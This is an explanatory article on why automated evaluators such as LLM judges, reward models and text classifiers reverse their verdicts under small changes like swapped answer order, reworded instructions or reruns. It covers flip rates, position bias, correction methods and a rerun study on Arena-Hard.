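# Automated evaluators whose verdicts reverse under small input changes

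## Automated evaluators and what counts as a reversed verdict

An automated evaluator is any program that grades, compares or classifies text. AI developers use these programs to score answers, rank competing systems, flag harmful writing and provide the training signal for new models. Schools, platforms and companies use them to guess whether a person or a machine wrote something. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, points out that a wrong guess is hard to correct because proving that you wrote something is harder than disputing that someone else did. Evaluators have replaced human readers in much of this work because they are cheap and fast. But a verdict sometimes reverses when someone changes only the order of two answers, the wording of the instruction, the layout, the named author or the way a script cleans the text beforehand.

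Most automated evaluators are LLM judges, reward models or classifiers. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score an answer or choose the better of two. Given two summaries of a news article, for example, it might return "A". A reward model is trained to give answers a numerical score, usually using pairs of answers that people have ranked. It might give one reply 2.3 and another 1.1, and developers use these scores to train a chatbot or select the best of several drafts. A classifier sorts text into fixed categories, typically by comparing a score with a threshold. For example, if a detector of machine-written text has a threshold of 0.5 and gives an essay a score of 0.83, it labels the essay "machine".

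There are also two common forms of judging. *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), writes the process as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidate texts and R is the result. Pointwise judging takes one candidate, for example to score a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Pairwise judging takes two, for example to decide which of two passages better answers a query. *LLMs-as-Judges*, by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), notes that an answer with a pointwise score of 5 does not necessarily beat an answer with a score of 4 when the same judge compares them directly.

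### Flips, reversals and where they show up

A flip is any change of verdict category between two runs, including a move into or out of a tie or a neutral label. A reversal is a flip to the opposite side, such as from A to B, from "machine" to "human", or from a positive measured effect to a negative one. The two counts can differ widely. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, compared two sets of instructions for the same judge and found that 41.6% of the verdicts flipped but only 4.0% reversed. Most of the other flips were changes to ties.

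A reversal can affect a single item, a ranking, or a research finding. Suppose a judge compares answers from systems X and Y on 500 prompts. Its verdict may switch from X to Y on one prompt, or the overall winner may switch across all 500. If a researcher uses the evaluator to measure an effect, the sign of that effect may change. This happened in Kirichenko's study, although there the evaluator changed and the text did not. The study used four measures to test whether rewording a writing task makes a model's text look more machine-written. Three of them, including a trained classifier, gave a negative effect, while the fourth, an LLM judge, gave a positive one. None of the four confidence intervals included zero, so sampling error is a poor explanation for the disagreement.

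Individual verdicts can reverse without changing the ranking. Suppose X wins 52 of 100 comparisons and Y wins 48. If ten of X's wins go to Y on a second run and nine of Y's go to X, 19 verdicts have reversed but X's total has only dropped to 51. Similarly, when Yorke ran an unchanged judge twice, 105 outcomes changed, 56 of them towards one model and 49 towards the other. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had one judge compare ten models with a fixed baseline in ten separate runs. Any two runs differed on about one verdict in twenty, yet no model's overall win or loss against the baseline ever changed. Reversals that cancel out matter little to someone who wants only the average, but they still affect anyone who uses the individual verdicts, for instance as training labels.

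### Flip rate, repeat baseline and excess flip rate

The flip rate is the share of items whose verdict category changes between two conditions, but not all authors use the term this way. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeats the same comparison many times and defines the flip rate as the share of runs that differ from the majority verdict. The two definitions give different numbers for the same behaviour. If 14% of the runs on a question go against the majority and only two verdicts are possible, two independent runs will differ with probability 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or about 24%.

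A flip after an edit does not show that the edit caused it, because the verdict might have changed anyway. The repeat baseline is the flip rate when the same evaluator judges the same input again. It is often above zero even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output. Ayyagari found baselines between 0.13% and 9.7%, depending on the judge, and suspects that the cause is how cloud services batch requests and round their arithmetic, but has not isolated it.

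The excess flip rate corrects for this. For two setups A and B, where a setup is the evaluator together with its instructions and input format, it is

excess(A, B) = flip rate between A and B − ½ × (repeat baseline of A + repeat baseline of B)

If 30% of verdicts differ between A and B, and the repeat baselines are 20% and 10%, the excess is 30% minus the average baseline of 15%, or 15 percentage points. Yorke uses this formula, averaging over every available pairing of runs.

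Suppose that on one item setup A returns verdict k with probability pₖ, setup B returns it with probability qₖ, and all runs are independent. Two runs of A then differ with probability 1 − Σpₖ², two runs of B with probability 1 − Σqₖ², and a run of A differs from a run of B with probability 1 − Σpₖqₖ. Substituting these into the formula gives an expected excess of ½ Σ(pₖ − qₖ)², which is zero exactly when both setups have the same probability of returning each verdict, and positive otherwise. A setup that is only more consistent therefore counts as different. If A splits evenly between two verdicts and B always returns one of them, the expected excess is 25 points, even though A returns B's verdict as often as the other. Yorke accepts this and counts it as part of the effect of changing the instructions.

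The repeat baseline assumes independent runs. If a provider reuses stored replies, the baseline will be too low and the excess too high.

### The margin model

How easily a verdict flips depends on how close the call was, and a simple model makes this precise. Let an evaluator compare two answers, and let its verdict be the sign of

m + d + e

Here m is the true score gap, meaning the first answer's score minus the second's before any edit or noise. It is "true" only on the evaluator's own scale, so it can be steady and still favour the worse answer. The edit shifts the score by d, and e is normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation s. The verdict favours the first answer if the sum is positive and the second if it is negative. The margin is the score's distance from the point where the verdict changes, which here is zero. The same model applies to a classifier if scores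 are measured as distances from its threshold.

When m is above 0, the verdict goes against m if e falls below −(m + d). The chance of this is Φ(−(m + d)/s), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The table gives this chance at s = 0.4 for a close pair and a clear one, each with no edit and with an edit that shifts the score by −0.3. The last three columns follow from the first two chances and the definitions above.

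| True gap m | Chance of a verdict against m, d = 0 | Same chance, d = −0.3 | Flip rate, unedited against edited | Mean repeat baseline | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 31% | 60% | 53.8% | 45.4% | 8.4 |
| 1.0 | under 1% | 4% | 4.6% | 4.5% | 0.1 |

The edit hardly matters on the clear pair, but it reverses the usual verdict on the close pair, where the first answer wins 69% of the time without the edit and 40% with it. The excess on the close pair is still only 8.4 points, because noise alone already flips that verdict nearly half the time. With s = 0.05 instead of 0.4, the same edit on the same pair gives an excess of about 95 points. A small excess from a noisy evaluator is therefore weak evidence that the edit had no effect.

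In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measure how much more agreement a judge loses when the instruction is reworded than when the prompt is repeated unchanged. In a discarded pilot, a wrongly set decoding parameter lowered agreement on identical prompts to 0.864, enough to hide the entire effect of rewording. They now do not interpret results where agreement on identical prompts is below 0.90.

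A repeat baseline of zero can mislead in the other direction. *Will the Judge Flip?*, a 2026 study of four small open-weight judges, repeated 100 comparisons without changing the input, and every verdict stayed the same. Swapping the order of the two answers changed between 19 and 47 of the 100 verdicts, depending on the judge. In the model's terms, s was close to zero and d was large.

The model has no ties. One can add them as a band around zero, and a modest shift will then push many verdicts into or out of the band before it carries any all the way across. This fits the gap between flips and reversals in Yorke's figures. The model also gives every item the same d, though real edits surely affect some items more than others. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) use a more elaborate version in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, modeling the log-odds of a verdict as the sum of an item-specific preference,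 the judge's general tendency, a shift from the changed condition (partly common to all judges and partly specific to one) and normally distributed noise. *BayesJudge* (2026) models answer order by adding to the preference a position term that changes sign when the answers are swapped.

Two papers support the central prediction that flips are more common where margins are small. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), each additional 0.1 of margin on the original prompt roughly halved the odds of a flip (odds ratio 0.47). In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one evaluator judged the same material five times, and its verdicts changed only on items whose average probability was within 0.1 of the 0.5 threshold.

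A flip on a close pair is weaker evidence of error than a flip on a clear pair. Brocai and Becker (2026) argue this in *Pair Difficulty Matters* from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise results into a ranking, in which the chance that one item beats another depends on the difference in their strengths. When the strengths are nearly equal, the verdict could go either way under the model, and a flip barely affects the ranking. When they are far apart, a flip is strong evidence of error. They tested six judges on two collections of texts that people had already rated. On the quarter of pairs with the widest gaps, a judge's consistency under swapped order correlated at 0.90 with how well it recovered the human ranking. On the closest quarter, the correlation was 0.25, which they could not distinguish from zero. These correlations rest on only twelve data points, but they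 are a reason to check which pairs produced any given flip rate.

### Stable is not the same as correct

None of these quantities measures whether a verdict is right. A judge that always chose the first answer would have a repeat baseline of zero and would be useless. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) make this point in *Reliability without Validity* and show a less extreme form of this problem in real judges. Two of those they tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a repeat reliability above 0.95 but also a strong position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of its place in the prompt. The JudgeSense score has the same limitation by design, since a judge that gets every item wrong but gives the same verdict under both wordings scores a perfect 1.0.

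Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested two frontier models on financial exam questions, giving them several altered versions of each question. Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 60% came with high consistency across the versions, and in 77.7% of those cases the model gave the identical wrong answer every time. The odds of an error were about eight times higher among inconsistent answers, but most answers were consistent, so most of the errors were too. The percentages may not carry over to LLM judges, because the models were answering questions rather than judging other texts, but the same explanation for why most errors are consistent applies to judges.

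A reversed verdict is a fault only if the edit was meaning-preserving, which here means that it left the judged property unchanged. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an edit that makes a sentence more formal. The verdict should stay the same if the criterion is whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, but it should change if the criterion is tone. The size of an edit doesn't show whether it is meaning-preserving, because changing two words can turn a claim about some cases into a claim about all of them, while a rewritten paragraph may claim exactly what it did before. Testers use the term "metamorphic relation" for an expectation about how a verdict should respond to a given edit.

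Chen and colleagues compare an evaluator that never changes its verdict to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They tested seven judges, set to a comparable level of stability, and found that 94.5% of verdicts stayed the same after edits that should not have mattered, but only 31.9% changed after edits that altered the correct verdict.

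## The same two answers in the opposite order

The simplest way to change a pairwise comparison without changing its meaning is to swap the two answers. A tester shows a judge answer A followed by answer B, records the winner, and then repeats the comparison with B first. The question, the instructions and the answers all stay the same, so the winner should too. If the judge must choose one answer each time, this swap test has four possible outcomes.

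| Winner with A first | Winner with B first | Position chosen | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | First, then second | Stable verdict for A |
| B | B | Second, then first | Stable verdict for B |
| A | B | First both times | Flip towards the first position |
| B | A | Second both times | Flip towards the second position |

Let F be the share of pairs on which the judge chooses the first position in both orders, and S the share on which it chooses the second in both orders. The flip rate is F + S. The judge's overall rate of choosing the first position is ½ + (F − S)/2, because when its verdict is stable, it chooses each position once. If F and S are both 20%, the judge chooses the first position exactly half the time, which looks unbiased, but its verdict flips on 40% of pairs. If the judge can declare a tie, each pair has nine possible outcomes.

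Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, ran one of the first systematic versions of this test on LLM judges. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for comparing chatbots, and had GPT-3.5 answer the first part of each question twice. Three judges then compared each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first, as Claude-v1's did on 75.0% of pairs.

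The standard prompt always called the first answer "Assistant A". When the researchers changed the labels, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2% and the share of pairs where it favoured the first position fell to 11.2%. Much of its apparent position bias was therefore a preference for the label. Swapping the answers but leaving the labels in place doesn't separate position bias from label bias.

For the rest of their experiments, Zheng and colleagues used a conservative rule. An answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and every inconsistent pair counts as a tie.

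### Recent measurements

The largest recent test is by Norman and colleagues, who collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in March and April 2026. They measured flip rates for 17 of these judges on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons and on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. The average flip rate was 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench, but judges differed widely. In the table, repeat reliability measures agreement between repeated runs, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

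| Judge | Repeat reliability, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Correct on JudgeBench (ties excluded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 95.6% |
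| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 96.4% |

On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B had both the highest repeat reliability and the highest flip rate of all 17 judges. On JudgeBench, the judges that flipped least also usually picked the right answer. The margin model predicts this, because a judge that can detect that one answer is wrong has a wide margin.

The same study measured position bias as the distance between the first answer's win rate and one half. This bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. By the formula above, a bias of 0.192 would require a flip rate of at least 38%, about twice the rate reported for that judge on MT-Bench. The formula assumes a forced choice, but these judges could declare ties, which may explain the mismatch. It is safer not to derive one figure from the other. The researchers switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning where they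 could, so judges that reason at length may behave differently.

Smaller models can do much worse. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, swapped the answers in 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of them for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. These rates include changes into and out of ties. They also include any random variation, because the researchers did not subtract the rate at which verdicts changed when the same input was repeated. Randomness need not account for much of such figures, though, because the judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* often changed their verdicts when the order was swapped but never when the same input was repeated.

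People are inconsistent too. When Feng and colleagues gave the same kind of test to human annotators, the inconsistency rate reached 33% on the harder comparisons.

Judges also differ in the direction of their bias. The three judges tested in *BayesJudge* all favoured the second position, but to different degrees. They compared pairs of news summaries, drawn from a set of 1,000 pairs, in both orders at temperature zero. *BayesJudge* models the log-odds that the first summary wins, ignoring ties, as 2θ + 2β, where θ is the judge's preference for that summary and β is its position bias, positive if it favours the first position. The estimates of β were −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If a judge had no preference between the summaries (θ = 0), the first would win about 45%, 24% and 1% of the verdicts that weren't ties, respectively. Claude Haiku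 4.5 had 908 order-sensitive pairs. It chose whichever summary came second both times on 794 of them, and whichever came first both times on one.

Yet Norman and colleagues found a flip rate of only 12.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench. The two studies used different material and prompts. The *BayesJudge* prompt asked for only a single letter, whereas Norman and colleagues also collected the judge's written reasoning. Neither study isolates the cause of the gap, but it is large enough that a position bias measured with one prompt and task should not be assumed to hold for another.

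### Pairs that hardly differ

Some of the highest flip rates occur when the two answers are nearly the same. In a benchmark by @LechMazur (2026), judges compared two lightly edited versions of one story in both orders. The median model reversed its verdict on 45% of the pairs where it picked a winner both times, and GPT-5.4 did so on 66%. On average, the models chose the first story 63% of the time and rated it 0.26 points higher on a seven-point scale, although Mistral Large 3 favored the second.

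The margin model explains why such pairs are so sensitive. Suppose the true gap between the scores of A and B is m, and the first position adds d to an answer's score. The measured gap is then m + d with A first and m − d with B first. Leaving noise aside, the verdict flips exactly when m is smaller in size than d, which is usually the case for two edits of one story. The flip rate is the share of pairs with gaps that small, so the same judge can have a low flip rate on one benchmark and a high one on another without any change in its bias.

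GPT-5.4 may be an example, since it flipped on only 10.5% to 11.4% of pairs in the 21-judge study. The comparison is rough, because @LechMazur ran the model at a setting labelled "high" and left undecided pairs out of the flip rate. Leaving them out also makes the ranking of models harder to interpret, because a judge can lower its flip rate by leaving close cases undecided. Xiaomi MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate in the ranking, 20%, but it reached a decision on only 55% of cases.

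In one study, Feng and colleagues varied how close the answers were. For each of 650 questions, they prepared an easy set of six answers from models of very different ability and a hard set of six answers from one model. Inconsistency was roughly 200% higher on the hard set, where even GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of pairs. The hard set is more realistic for a developer who uses a judge to pick the best of several drafts from the same model.

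### When the preferred answer always comes first

Position bias can also inflate an evaluator's measured accuracy if the tester always puts the better answer in the same place. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) describes such a case from an earlier version of the paper. The evaluator was a small neural network that used a language model's internal activations to predict which of two replies a person had preferred. Its data came from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic collection of conversations in which people chose between two final replies.

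Kirin had trained the network with the replies in random order but tested it with the preferred reply always first. In that order, the network picked the preferred reply in 94.9% of 8,552 pairs. With the preferred reply second, its accuracy fell to 19.2%. In 75.8% of pairs, it chose whichever reply came first in both orders. These figures imply that it chose the preferred reply in both orders on only 19.1% of pairs, and the rejected reply in both orders on about 5%.

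To measure what the network had learned about the replies themselves, Kirin split each score into two parts. Let s(c, r) be the score with the preferred reply c first and the rejected reply r second, where a positive score means that the network picks whichever reply comes first. Then

content part = ½ [s(c, r) − s(r, c)]

order part = ½ [s(c, r) + s(r, c)]

A constant bonus for the first position cancels out of the content part and remains in the order part. The order part was on average 1.5 times as large as the content part. With the content part alone, the network was right on 64.7% of pairs, better than chance but far below 94.9%.

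The earlier version included a check for order effects that could not detect this one. The check measured the correlation between the scores in the two orders, and adding the same bonus to every score leaves a correlation unchanged, however large the bonus is. On 100 pairs the correlation was −0.94, which seemed to show that the network's scores depended on the replies and not on their positions.

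The bias also distorted the choice of training length. Kirin had originally reported that accuracy rose from 83.3% after one pass through the training data to 95.2% after two, then fell to 62.4% after five. Order-independent accuracy hardly changed over the same period, from 63.7% to 65.3%. The rise and fall came from the bonus for the first position, so the version with the best test score also had the strongest position bias.

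Norman and colleagues avoided a similar problem with RewardBench, a collection of preferred and rejected answers. The standard loader for such tests puts the preferred answer first in every pair, so they randomized the order before running their judges.

### Judging both orders, and what that cannot recover

Counting inconsistent pairs as ties prevents an answer from winning on position alone, but it doubles the number of judgments and can discard information. It would turn about 76% of Kirin's pairs into ties. Averaging the scores from the two orders, which is equivalent to using the content part, still gives a winner for those pairs. Since averaging was right on 64.7% of all pairs, it must have been right on about 60% of the pairs that flipped. On those pairs, the position bonus had outweighed the network's weak preference. When an evaluator provides scores or probabilities, averaging them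 is therefore better than comparing only the final verdicts.

Averaging cannot create a preference where the judge has none. If a judge always chose the first answer, every pair would average to a tie, even if one answer was excellent and the other nonsense. Those ties would look the same as ties between equally good answers. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, the verdict from the first order was correct on 60% to 69% of the stable pairs but only 47% to 51% of the flipping ones. Exactly one of the two verdicts on a flipping pair is correct, so a figure near 50% means that neither order was more reliable.

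Counting flipped verdicts as ties removes the position bias, but it also pulls win rates towards 50% and can hide most of the difference between two systems. Suppose 70% of pairs flip, each counting as half a win for each side, and system X wins 60% of the rest. X's overall win rate is then 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 50% = 53%.

A stable verdict does not prove that the judge has a preference, either. A judge that chose at random would pick the same answer in both orders half the time, and the tie rule would record those chance agreements as wins. Repeating each order would reveal such a judge but require still more evaluations.

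Judging each pair once, in a random order, takes half as many judgments as using both orders. Zheng and colleagues note that this can work at a large scale, because the bias helps each system about equally often. Random ordering does not remove the bias from any single verdict, so it is a poor way to label individual pairs. Kirin's network would have scored 57.1% under random order, compared with 64.7% when both orders were averaged.

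Changing the prompt can also help. When Zheng and colleagues added three worked examples, GPT-4's consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, but each call cost four times as much, making this more expensive than judging twice. Feng and colleagues had judges write their own grading criteria first, which reduced inconsistency by 16.1%.

### Estimating the position effect

A statistical model can estimate the position effect and remove it from a ranking without a second judgment of every pair. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, do this by adding an order term to the Bradley–Terry model. For one judge comparing systems i and j, their model is

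log-odds that i beats j = sᵢ − sⱼ + a·b

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the strengths of the two systems in that judge's view, b is the judge's position effect, and a is +1 if i comes first and −1 if it comes second. The ranking then uses only the strengths.

This works only if the order varies enough across comparisons. If i always comes before j, we can estimate the sum sᵢ − sⱼ + b but not its parts, so a stronger system looks the same as a bias towards the first position. Showing the pair in both orders solves the problem, because the two log-odds differ by 2b. A cycle of different pairs can also solve it. If X comes before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X, adding the three log-odds cancels the strengths and leaves 3b, even though no pair appears twice.

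A common design fails this requirement because every new system is compared with the same baseline, and the baseline always comes first. The comparisons then form no cycles, and no amount of data can distinguish a strong baseline from a biased judge.

Cai and colleagues also show that averaging the two orders before fitting an ordinary Bradley–Terry model distorts the estimated strengths. Suppose a judge has b = 2, X is one unit stronger than Y, and Y is one unit stronger than Z. Averaged over both orders, X beats Y 61% of the time, Y beats Z 61% of the time, and X beats Z 74% of the time. Under an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the first two results imply that X beats Z only 71% of the time. The winner of each pair is still right, but no single set of strengths fits all three results.

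To test the method, the researchers collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges on three collections of human preferences. In one experiment, they swapped the usual order in only 5% of comparisons for five order-sensitive judges. A model that pooled the judges and ignored order became markedly worse at predicting human votes that had not been used to fit it. The models with an order term stayed stable, even after the researchers added eight artificial judges that responded only to position.

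The method assumes that each judge has one constant position effect, and it does not allow for ties. The contrasting results for Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest that an effect estimated on one task may not apply to another. Because the method estimates the overall strength of each system, it can correct a leaderboard but cannot determine which of two answers was better on a particular prompt. Removing the position effect does not make a judge agree with people, so Cai and colleagues then use a limited number of human comparisons to adjust the estimated strengths.

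### Predicting a flip after one pass

A tester who knew in advance which verdicts were likely to flip would need a second judgment only for those pairs. *Will the Judge Flip?* tests whether a judge's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, can predict these flips. The researchers recorded the activations of four small open-weight judges just before each verdict and trained a linear classifier on them to predict whether swapping the answers would change the winner. Training required verdicts in both orders, but each prediction used only the activations from the first order.

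Swapping the order of the two answers flipped 31.5% to 50.4% of verdicts on 534 JudgeBench pairs, depending on the judge. Classifiers that predict which pairs will flip had AUROCs from 0.621 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.850 for Qwen3-8B. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen flipping pair receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen stable pair, so guessing gives 0.5. A simpler predictor that used the judge's stated confidence, its verdict scores, its first choice and the lengths of the answers scored 0.062 to 0.113 lower. Without retraining, the classifiers had AUROCs from 0.685 to 0.853 on 1,802 MT-Bench comparisons.

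For Qwen3-8B, the method could be good enough to decide which pairs to check first. For Llama-3.1-8B on JudgeBench, it is modestly better than guessing, and a tester who relied on it would miss many flips. The researchers did not measure how many second judgments the method would save or how long extracting the activations would take. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which rules out closed models such as GPT-5.4. Anyone applying it to new material would still need to judge a sample of pairs in both orders to check whether the predictions hold.

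## One benchmark judge, rerun and reworded

Judging each pair in both orders cancels a constant position bias, but the combined verdict can still change when someone reruns the judge or rewrites its instructions. Yorke measured both effects in October 2026 on the 500 hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, about half of them coding tasks and the rest mathematics. In this benchmark, an LLM judge compares a model's answers with a fixed baseline model's. Yorke used the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and the baseline, o3-mini, throughout and changed only the setup of the judge, GPT-4.1.

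The judge compares each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and each time picks one of five labels, from "significantly better" for one answer, through a tie, to "significantly better" for the other. Yorke codes the labels from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favouring GPT-4.1 mini, and averages the two results. A positive average is a win, a negative one a loss, and zero a tie. A tie in one order and a slight preference in the other average to 0.5 or −0.5, which counts as a win or a loss. The aggregate score is 50 plus 25 times the mean of these averages, so 50 means the two models are level.

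The eight setups combine three choices:

- **Criteria.** Arena-Hard's own instructions tell the judge to write its own answer first, and then to consider errors, helpfulness, relevance, concision and creativity. The accuracy-first version puts factual and technical correctness above everything else.
- **Output.** The judge either reasons in writing before giving its label or gives the label alone.
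- **Description.** The prompt either says nothing about the type of task or says that it is coding assistance.

The default setup uses Arena-Hard's criteria, written reasoning and no description. Yorke ran it three times and the other seven setups twice each. All the runs took place on one day and used a fixed version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero.

### Rerunning the same setup

The three default runs scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, a spread of about one point. Yet on average, two runs gave different outcomes on 21.2% of prompts. The verdict reversed on only 2.0% of prompts, and the other changes were into or out of a tie.

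A one-point difference matters little when comparing two models, but it can change a model's place in a longer ranking. Yorke scored the three runs by Arena-Hard's own method, alongside published judgments of 27 other models. GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28. Its rank shifted this much because several nearby models scored within about two points of it.

Most of the flips were on prompts with small margins. Yorke measured each prompt's margin in one default run and counted flips between the other two, so that noise in the runs being compared could not also affect which prompts looked close. The flip rate was 43.4% at a margin of zero, 33.8% at 0.5, 17.6% at 1, 4.3% at 1.5 and 5.5% at 2. The rule that turns half-point averages into wins and losses adds only a little instability, since counting them as ties lowers the overall flip rate from 21.2% to 19.3%.

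These rates are probably higher than usual, because Yorke chose two models whose published win rate against each other was close to 50%. A pair with a wider gap in ability should have fewer close calls.

Most of the prompts have no answer that a program can check, so the study doesn't show which verdicts were right. One exception is a programming problem with three worked examples. GPT-4.1 mini's code failed all three and o3-mini's passed them all, but in a May run the default setup gave GPT-4.1 mini a decisive win. A repeat in August reversed the verdict. The accuracy-first setup had already preferred o3-mini's code in May. This is a single case, and the provider may have changed the judge model between May and August.

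### Changing the instructions

The table compares the seven other setups with the default and gives each one's excess over the average of the two repeat baselines.

| Setup | Average score | Flip rate against default | Own repeat baseline | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.5 | – | 21.2% | – |
| Coding description | 53.9 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy first | 53.0 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 |
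| Accuracy first, coding description | 53.1 | 28.2% | 19.3% | 7.9 |
| Label only | 49.4 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 |
| Label only, coding description | 49.9 | 37.7% | 7.0% | 23.6 |
| Accuracy first, label only | 49.5 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 |
| All three changes | 49.7 | 44.3% | 3.4% | 32.0 |

For the label-only setup, the calculation is 41.6 − (21.2 + 5.6)/2 = 28.2 points. The choice of baseline matters here because the two setups differ in repeatability. Subtracting only the default's baseline would give about 20 points, and only the label-only baseline would give 36.

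In the comparison mentioned earlier, verdicts reversed on only 4.0% of prompts. Another 31.4% became ties and 6.2% stopped being ties, so the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. More ties pull the aggregate score towards 50, and all four label-only setups scored just below 50. The overall winner therefore changed from GPT-4.1 mini to o3-mini, although a score of 49.4 is better read as a draw.

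Yorke does not attribute this change to the missing reasoning alone, because the label-only version of Arena-Hard's criteria also omits the instructions to write a reference answer and to correct mistakes. The two accuracy-first versions differ in little besides the reasoning. The share of ties still rose from 21.1% to 52.7% when the reasoning was dropped, which suggests that its absence accounts for much of the effect.

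The accuracy-first setup with reasoning changed the aggregate score by only −0.5 points (95% confidence interval −1.9 to 1.0), but 26.9% of outcomes flipped and 5.1% of prompts reversed, more than under the label-only setup. These flips are not necessarily faults, because the edit changed what the judge was asked to reward. A judge told to put correctness first should sometimes choose a different answer. Someone who reads only the aggregate score could miss such a change in the instructions.

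The coding description is closer to a harmless edit, at least on coding prompts. The excess there was 2.2 points (interval −0.4 to 5.0), which Yorke could not distinguish from zero. On the mathematics prompts, where the description is false, the excess was 5.5 points and the interval excluded zero.

Across all 17 runs, only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete results (26.4%) kept the same outcome. This figure depends on the number of runs and setups, since each additional run is another chance for an outcome to change. Prompts with wide margins were more likely to keep the same outcome, but even at the widest margin, the seven changed setups flipped an average of 10.3 percentage points more prompts than reruns did.

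Yorke also tried different judges under the default instructions in May. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the aggregate score by only 0.18 points but changed 38.3% of outcomes, which was 19.0 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1's flip rate between May and August.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is, and at zero the program takes the token with the highest score. The text can still vary between runs at zero because a hosted model does not always compute the same scores for the same input.

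The reason begins with rounding. A computer rounds the result of each arithmetic step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. A computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 when it is added to such a large number, but it evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

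In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab attributed the variation mainly to server load, in passages that Willison (2025) quotes. Providers process requests from many users together in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size can change how the machine divides up a calculation, and with it the rounding. The same request can therefore produce slightly different scores at different times. Many people assume instead that the order of additions varies because the parallel parts of a graphics chip finish at unpredictable times. The company rejects this as the main cause, arguing that a typical pass through a model usually contains no addition whose order depends on which part finishes first.

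These differences are tiny, but they can change which token the judge outputs when two have nearly equal scores. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so one changed word can lead the judge's written reasoning to a different conclusion. A short label has fewer tokens that could change, which may be why Yorke's label-only setups had repeat baselines of 2.0% to 7.0%, while the setups with reasoning had baselines of 17.7% to 21.2%. Yorke did not test this explanation, though, and the label-only judge's many ties may also have made it more repeatable.

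Software that does the arithmetic in the same way for every batch size can remove this source of variation, and Thinking Machines Lab released code for the purpose. Most people who use a judge through a provider's interface cannot install it. Researchers who run open-weight models themselves have more control, which fits the repeat baseline of zero in *Will the Judge Flip?*

### How much other judges vary

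Ayyagari reran four hosted judges ten times and found much lower repeat baselines than Yorke did. On the 500 prompts of an older Arena-Hard version, the baseline averaged 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Yorke suggests several reasons for the gap between these figures and 21.2%. Yorke's two models were nearly tied, each outcome depended on two calls instead of one, and half-point averages counted as wins or losses. Ayyagari's judges also wrote an explanation before each verdict, so written reasoning cannot fully account for the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 may also look more repeatable than it is, because Ayyagari did not prevent the provider from reusing stored replies.

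The 4.9% average comes from a minority of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of comparisons. On the unstable 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The other judges had similar rates of disagreement on their own unstable comparisons, from 34% to 40%, and differed mainly in how many comparisons were unstable.

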